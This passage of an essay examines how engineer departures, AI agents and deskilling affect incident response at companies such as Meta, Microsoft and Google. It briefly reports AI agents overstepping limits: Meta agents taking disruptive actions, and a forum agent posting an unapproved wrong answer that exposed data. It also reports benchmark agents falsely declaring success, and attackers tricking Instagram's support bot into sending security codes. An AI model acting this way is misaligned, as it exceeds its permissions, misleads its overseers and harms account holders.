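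The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025) draws on the account of Gavin McCullagh, a senior principal engineer at Amazon who helped to resolve the outage from start to finish. His involvement shows that AWS had at least one very senior engineer on the repair throughout, but not how many others were missing. As an employee, he also has a reason to defend the company. Neither he nor Quinn was well placed to settle the dispute, since Quinn was judging from outside and McCullagh could hardly report what an absent colleague would have noticed.

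Surfing Complexity blames such outages on the complexity that automation adds, which would have slowed a team of veterans too. Quinn's explanation would be more convincing if somebody could name a former engineer who knew about the race between the Enactors or had dealt with the same collapse before.

### Meta's smaller teams

Meta's restructuring in 2026 is more informative because the company moved a large number of engineers within a few weeks and was counting incidents at the time. Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes Project OT, a plan from January under which agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, supervised by smaller teams. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and November.

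Meta laid off about 10% of its staff on 20 May. The night before, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called off planning for more cuts in November. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta also moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Meta says it asked some teams to plan for various scenarios and never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce.

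Some teams at Meta lost people who were hard to replace. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that some teams were cut by 30% to 40% and then struggled with their workloads. Other teams lost key engineers, and their "critical domain knowledge", when those engineers were moved to labelling data for AI training. Former colleagues could in principle still have messaged them, so a team can evidently lose the use of someone's knowledge even when that person stays at the company.

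The losses may have been worse because Meta wrote so little down. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a 2022 description of the company as having surprisingly little documentation for a large technology firm and very few comments in its code. Meta's agents had drawn their deepest findings about the data pipeline from such comments, so agents presumably have less to find in code without them.

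Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, collects the figures that Reuters found in Meta's internal posts:

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent fixing those incidents | +70% |

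If the last two figures cover the same incidents, staff spent about 20% more time on each one (1.7 / 1.4 ≈ 1.2). We would expect this if the people who knew the systems had left, but also if agents were causing larger and stranger failures. The number of incidents grew much more slowly than the number of code changes, and about as fast as the number of features that reached users.

It is difficult to blame the layoffs for Meta's reliability problems, because engineers had reported some of them earlier. In March, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" from the surge in AI-written code. An internal post in April described unsupervised agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". The figures for code and features come from a post in early June, about two weeks after the layoffs, but they cover changes over a year.

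A security failure at Instagram gives a clearer idea of what a depleted team might miss. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed a flaw in an AI tool had let attackers into the accounts. An attacker told the support bot that an account had been stolen and asked it to send the security code to a new email address. The system didn't check that the address belonged to the account's owner. Insiders blamed code that AI had both written and reviewed, according to a Chinese report, *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026). They also said that the trust and safety team had lost about half its people, including several veterans.

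Almost any security engineer would have asked for the missing check, so it didn't require knowledge that only those veterans had. If the insiders are right, Meta had too few people left with the time and authority to examine the tool and hold it back.

In April, Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents for office work, according to SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026). Such recordings would leave out an engineer's reasons for those actions. Cornelißen reports that Meta later paused the programme and let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

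### Microsoft's 11,000 messages

Many of Microsoft's business customers lost their email for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) summarises Reuters' coverage of internal memos about the repair. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats. The diagnostic data they needed was spread across several internal tracking systems, and one vice president compared the confusion to a "fog of war". Microsoft now aims to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by adding agents that help engineers diagnose faults and search the data faster.

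That seems a sensible job for agents. Nobody can follow 11 busy chats at once, and Google says its tool for assembling diagnostic dashboards saves substantial time. But an agent can only gather data from the systems it can reach, and someone has to know which systems to connect. During an outage, a veteran may also know that one dashboard always lags by ten minutes, or that the person who understands the mail queue is in a different chat.

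Microsoft has been cutting its workforce for the past year, and several writers connect the cuts to the outage. Landymore mentions both but offers no evidence that one caused the other. In the opinion piece *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026) blames that month's outages at Microsoft and elsewhere on executives' enthusiasm for AI, including the replacement of experienced developers. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) blames years of deferred maintenance and incentives that favour speed. He points out that the organisations themselves attributed the outages to routine work, such as installing a router or testing disaster recovery, and to ordinary software faults. Neither writer shows that a team that had kept its experienced engineers would have recovered sooner.

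### What a record or an agent can replace

When an experienced engineer leaves, an organisation can lose facts about the system, the reasons behind past decisions, knowledge of who knows what, and someone with the standing to stop a risky change. The evidence that these can be replaced is much stronger for facts than for standing.

**Facts about the system** survive well if someone writes them down and keeps them current. Xerox's technicians did better with tips from colleagues they had never met, and agents did better with curated skills. Neither case shows what happens after the person who wrote the tip or skill has left and the system has changed.

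**The reasons behind past decisions** are less likely to be in the files, and a successor can easily guess them wrongly. Zhao and colleagues found that agents made fewer wrong deletions when the user gave a reason the agents could check, which is indirect evidence that recording reasons would help. If a runbook rule read "No database changes on Fridays, because the only person who can undo them is off", for example, an agent could check the rota. But the agents in those tests had only one simple reason to verify. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent can use a departed engineer's notes to tell when an old decision no longer makes sense.

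**Knowledge of who knows what** can help a group work better. In a 1995 study by Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote, students learned to assemble a radio, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, they all built one from memory in groups of three. Those who had trained with the same partners remembered more and made fewer mistakes, partly because they knew which of them was good at which part. In a follow-up study published in 2000, Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky trained people separately and then gave each group a written note about its members' skills. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together.

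So a record can replace this knowledge, at least when three people are working on a radio. In a company with thousands of engineers, the record would be out of date within weeks. An agent could keep a better one by checking who has recently repaired each service, although it would miss the person whom colleagues always consult informally but who never makes the repairs.

Agents can also make it harder to find the right person. An employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an agent answered without waiting for the employee's approval. The Australian Computer Society reports that a colleague followed the inaccurate answer. For nearly two hours, engineers could see user and company data they weren't authorised to see. Meta responded that this wouldn't have happened if the engineer had known better or made other checks. But people ask on a forum because they don't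 know the answer, and a confident wrong reply may keep a colleague who does know it from seeing the question.

**The standing to stop a risky change** is partly formal, since a company can give anyone a button that halts a release. But whether people use it, and whether a manager overrules them, depends on their reputation. An engineer who predicted the last two outages can delay a launch by saying she doesn't like the look of it. Her replacement may have the same doubt but will need to prove it, probably at short notice.

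Guardrails replace some of this, because a service like Google's Actus can refuse an action without persuading anybody, but only for dangers it measures. A capable agent might notice other dangers and object, but there seems to be no study of whether managers will hold a launch because an agent objects. Managers don't always listen to experienced people either. Meta's infrastructure teams gave their warnings two months before the layoffs went ahead.

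### How to find out

A company with good incident records could measure what it loses when engineers leave by comparing how long similar incidents last before and after a departure, then doing the same for teams that lost nobody. Suppose a team's three longest-serving engineers leave, and its average repair time rises from 60 minutes to 90. Over the same months, a similar team that kept everyone goes from 60 to 80 because agents are changing the code much faster. The departures then account for about 10 of the first team's extra 30 minutes.

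The comparison also needs departures unrelated to the state of the system, such as retirements and long parental leaves, because engineers may leave a service that is already failing. The company should look at rare incidents separately, since runbooks may keep routine repairs fast long after experienced engineers have left. Any one team has few rare incidents, so the study would have to cover hundreds of teams. It could also count how often someone phones a former colleague for help, to detect losses that don't show up in repair times.

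No published study of operations teams seems to have done this. The nearest is probably Audris Mockus's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects* (2010), which followed a large software project and found that recent departures from a group were associated with more defects reported by customers. The evidence comes from software rather than shipbuilding, but it concerns faults in the product, not how quickly people repaired them. The study also doesn't rule out that people were leaving the parts of the project in the worst condition.

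Meta and Microsoft have enough teams and incidents to make the comparison. Microsoft will presumably track its repair times now that it has a one-hour goal. But if it adds agents to every team while thousands of employees are leaving, the company-wide average won't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the departures.

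## Can the people who remain still take over from the agents?

An engineer can also lose her skills without leaving. Suppose she stays for three years while agents handle nearly every alert, and then an agent calls her because it can't find the cause of a fault. She still has her job title and system access, but she hasn't diagnosed anything by herself in more than a year.

Such calls will probably continue for some time. The best agent in *Incident-Arena* (2026), running GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on its 20 realistic operations tasks. Agents commonly failed by making repairs that didn't last, declaring success too early or doing things they weren't allowed to do.

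### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the person who gets this call may be unready for it. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument needs little translation:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The operator keeps the rest, which is whatever nobody could work out how to automate.
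2. The operator now watches the automation and takes over when it can't cope. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.
3. Routine work was what built and maintained that skill. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge less easily the less they use it. After enough time spent watching, an experienced operator may be an inexperienced one again.
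4. The operator also arrives without a feel for what is going on. People who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.
5. The first generation of operators hides the problem, because they used to run the plant manually. Automated plants are "riding on their skills", and their successors won't have them.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

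InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports a discussion in which incident responders make the same argument about agents, calling it the "Leftover Principle". Software engineers have little manual skill to lose, so the third step applies mainly to their memory and diagnosis. But their systems change faster than most plants, so after a year away from routine repairs, an engineer will have forgotten some things and will remember others that are no longer true.

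### What happened to the endoscopists

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible polyps during colonoscopies. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

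The study had no control group, so another change may explain the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients differed before and after in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

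| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappears in an analysis that allows for differences between doctors, some of whom did very few procedures in the last phase. But the trial can't rule out a modest loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

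The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital more than an operations team, which needs its engineers' skills in the first hour after an agent fails.

Endoscopists also look for polyps several times a day, whereas in operations, monitoring software already does most of the looking and the skill at risk is diagnosis. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), Gan and Gan cite research showing that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, and that pilots who rely on automation keep their control skills better than the thinking that manual flight requires. Among 126 airline pilots in another study they cite, recent practice predicted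 performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. What an engineer has repaired this quarter may likewise be a better guide to her skill than her 15 years of service.

### Learning with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is closer to operations because it tested debugging. In this randomised experiment, 52 software engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had worked alone averaged 67%, and those with the assistant averaged 50%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant.

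The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned to debug by resolving them. How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, 12 engineers who relied on it heavily to write or fix code averaged below 40%, while another 12 who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged at least 65%. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

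The quiz followed within minutes, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and answered questions in a chat window. An agent that repairs a fault overnight gives the engineer even less chance to learn, because she doesn't see the errors.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on on-call engineers. The eight engineers who worked with D'Antonio and Xie's runbook agent were trained to read its output, but the trial didn't measure what they could do without it. *ARGUS* (2026) includes interviews with six on-call engineers about how useful they found its agent, which diagnoses Kubernetes faults. Even accurate answers wouldn't show whether the engineers were getting worse at diagnosing faults themselves.

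People can also fail to take over without having lost any skill. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's advice, and then made a final choice. When the researchers made the advice worse, the score for final choices fell from 0.70 to 0.21 over the next five trials, and recovered only to 0.33 in the five after that. The participants' first answers hardly changed, so they still had the ability but let the advice override it. An engineer who inherits an agent's wrong diagnosis might do the same, and more practice at diagnosis wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

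### How a team renews its knowledge

Operations engineers have mostly learned by doing the work. Li and colleagues, who built the Self-Defining Operator, describe how an engineer who has seen a type of fault before can go straight to the likely cause, and how on-call rotations spread this experience across a team. Agents affect each of the usual ways of learning.

A new engineer often starts by shadowing a veteran on call. If an agent resolves the alert in four minutes, the newcomer has no investigation to watch. If the veteran only approves an agent's proposals, the newcomer learns which ones the veteran approves but not how she would have found the cause.

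The newcomer would normally practise next on routine tickets. Suppose a team of six handles 120 incidents a year, 108 routine and 12 hard, so each engineer gets 18 routine incidents and two hard ones. If agents then resolve 100 of the routine incidents, each engineer still gets two hard ones but only one or two routine ones. The newcomer's ratio of routine to hard incidents falls from nine to one to about one to one.

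*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports such a shift in a large network operation, where the number of incidents that needed people fell significantly. The paper counts this as a benefit, because engineers can concentrate on new kinds of failure and the playbooks preserve what senior engineers know. Both help engineers who already have the experience. The total number of incidents may also grow. If a company makes four times as many changes and the same share of them cause trouble, a team whose agents resolve three quarters of its incidents will have as many left as before, and those will be harder.

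Incident reviews might survive better. D'Antonio and Xie note that their engineers were expected to update the runbook after incidents, but that this had low priority. Agents could do this kind of paperwork, and Google's command-line assistant can already file the follow-up tasks and export the finished postmortem. But engineers have to work out what happened in order to write a postmortem, and they may only skim one they are given. Perhaps nobody will read it if an agent handled the incident alone. A team that did study such reports could learn a lot, since an agent's log can include every explanation it considered, and most veterans forget to mention some of theirs.

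### Fewer junior engineers

Junior engineers arrive with knowledge from courses and books and pick up the rest at work. If AI supplies the book knowledge more cheaply, a company has less reason to hire them, even though it will later want the experienced engineers they would have become.

In 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen proposed that AI replaces "the book-learning that forms the core of formal education" but may be less able to replace tacit knowledge, "the idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

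The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The fall in young workers' employment came from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals.

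Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested their explanation. They rated each occupation's reliance on codified knowledge, mainly by the education it requires, and on tacit knowledge, mainly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied more on codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that relied more on tacit knowledge. After they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for tacit knowledge remained, but the result for codified knowledge was no longer significant. They call the exercise suggestive. Required experience is a crude measure of tacit knowledge, since people could easily write down some of what they learn on the job.

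The size of the decline is uncertain as well. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only two in the government's American Community Survey. Later work points in several directions:

- *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses another government survey, with data up to September 2026. It finds a relative decline of roughly an eighth for young workers in exposed jobs, although their actual number hardly changed.
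- *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites evidence that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. That looks more like a general hiring slump.
- In South Korea, advertisements for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level positions, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). The paper warns that it is hard to show that AI was the cause.
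- *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) finds managers less willing to use AI instead of a new junior when the task is complex, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They expect AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people too.

None of these figures covers operations engineers separately. They make a future shortage of experienced engineers plausible, but a company could learn more by counting how many people on its own on-call rota have less than three years' experience.

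### Google's case for letting manual skills go

Google's reliability engineers consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially. They want people's expertise to shift to setting limits for agents, checking the data used to test them, and overseeing how they behave.

There is a good argument for this. Google expects AI to multiply the amount of new code by four or more, and people can't review or repair that much by hand. Some old habits, such as starting by undoing the most recent change, are becoming less safe. If dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove a security fix made since then. Some manual skills are no longer worth keeping. Once Google's Decider handled database failovers, engineers had little reason to practise them by hand.

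It is unclear where the new expertise would come from. An engineer can learn the capacity check for draining a cell from arithmetic alone. But it helps to have drained some cells and watched what happened when deciding how much room to leave, or what to do when the failing cell's traffic is causing the fault. Similarly, anyone checking data can confirm that a drain took place, but judging whether it was the right repair takes someone who could have chosen it. Bainbridge also described this problem, in which a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge its decisions.

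Engineers could acquire some of this judgement in other ways, such as studying agents' logs or analysing a system's controls for possible harm, as Google already does. Those methods might work as well as repairing things, but Google's paper doesn't describe any such training or give evidence for it. The paper is convincing about skills that mostly involve carrying out known steps, but much less so about diagnosis, which people will still need because AI Operator is designed to hand them the incidents it can't solve.

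A company may let that skill decline even if its managers foresee the consequences. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. The better the checker, the less a skilled person adds while it works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their example, an organisation with a weak checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the best checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. These figures come from Gan and Gan's assumptions, not from measurements of any company.

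Promising to retrain people after a failure doesn't solve this, because training takes time. Suppose a team loses 10% of its skill each month and new training takes four months to help. Gan and Gan calculate that the team must start with about 37% more skill than it needs (1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37) to stay above the minimum until the training helps.

### Explanations, drills and manual work

The easiest remedy is to have agents explain their actions. AI Operator shows its reasoning as it works and includes it when it hands over an incident. This should help with Bainbridge's fourth step, since the engineer doesn't have to start from nothing, but it may not maintain her skill. Shen and Tamkin's engineers did better when they asked for explanations, but they had to think of the questions themselves. Bainbridge argued that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice at working things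 out. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, adds that people who review an AI's analysis may check what it found instead of looking for what it missed. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading an agent's explanations keeps on-call engineers able to diagnose faults alone.

Failure drills have better support, though it comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Operations is well suited to drills because engineers can break a copy of the real system, as researchers do when they test agents. InfoQ's incident responders recommend regular drills but offer no measurements, and there seems to be no controlled study of whether drills maintain on-call engineers' skills.

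Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody knows about. Trainers can still use faults that are new to the trainee and teach general strategies for unfamiliar ones. At least some drills should exclude agents, to show what people can do without them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes a similar point about 10,419 competitive programmers. Programmers who use AI to avoid practice can produce the same work with it as those who use it to practise better, but supervised contests that ban AI seem to show the difference between them.

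The remaining option is to do some of the real work by hand. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant for a short period in each shift, and some regulators now set a minimum. In the United States, an airline pilot needs at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. The evidence that recent practice helps pilots is observational, and Gan and Gan cite no evidence that these particular minimums are the right ones.

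Manual work on a live system delays repairs, but a team could limit it to minor incidents. If an agent takes three minutes to repair a fault and an engineer takes 30, giving engineers one minor incident in ten adds 2.7 minutes per incident on average. The agent could work on the same fault in the background and step in if the engineer got stuck. Google already runs A/B tests on its incident tools, so it could assign incidents at random and later test whether engineers with more manual practice handle an unfamiliar drill better.

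A company would also have to check that the practice happens. In 2016, three years after the US aviation regulator urged airlines to include more manual flying, government auditors found that the regulator could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. An operations team could use its incident records to count how many faults each engineer diagnosed without an agent in the past 90 days.
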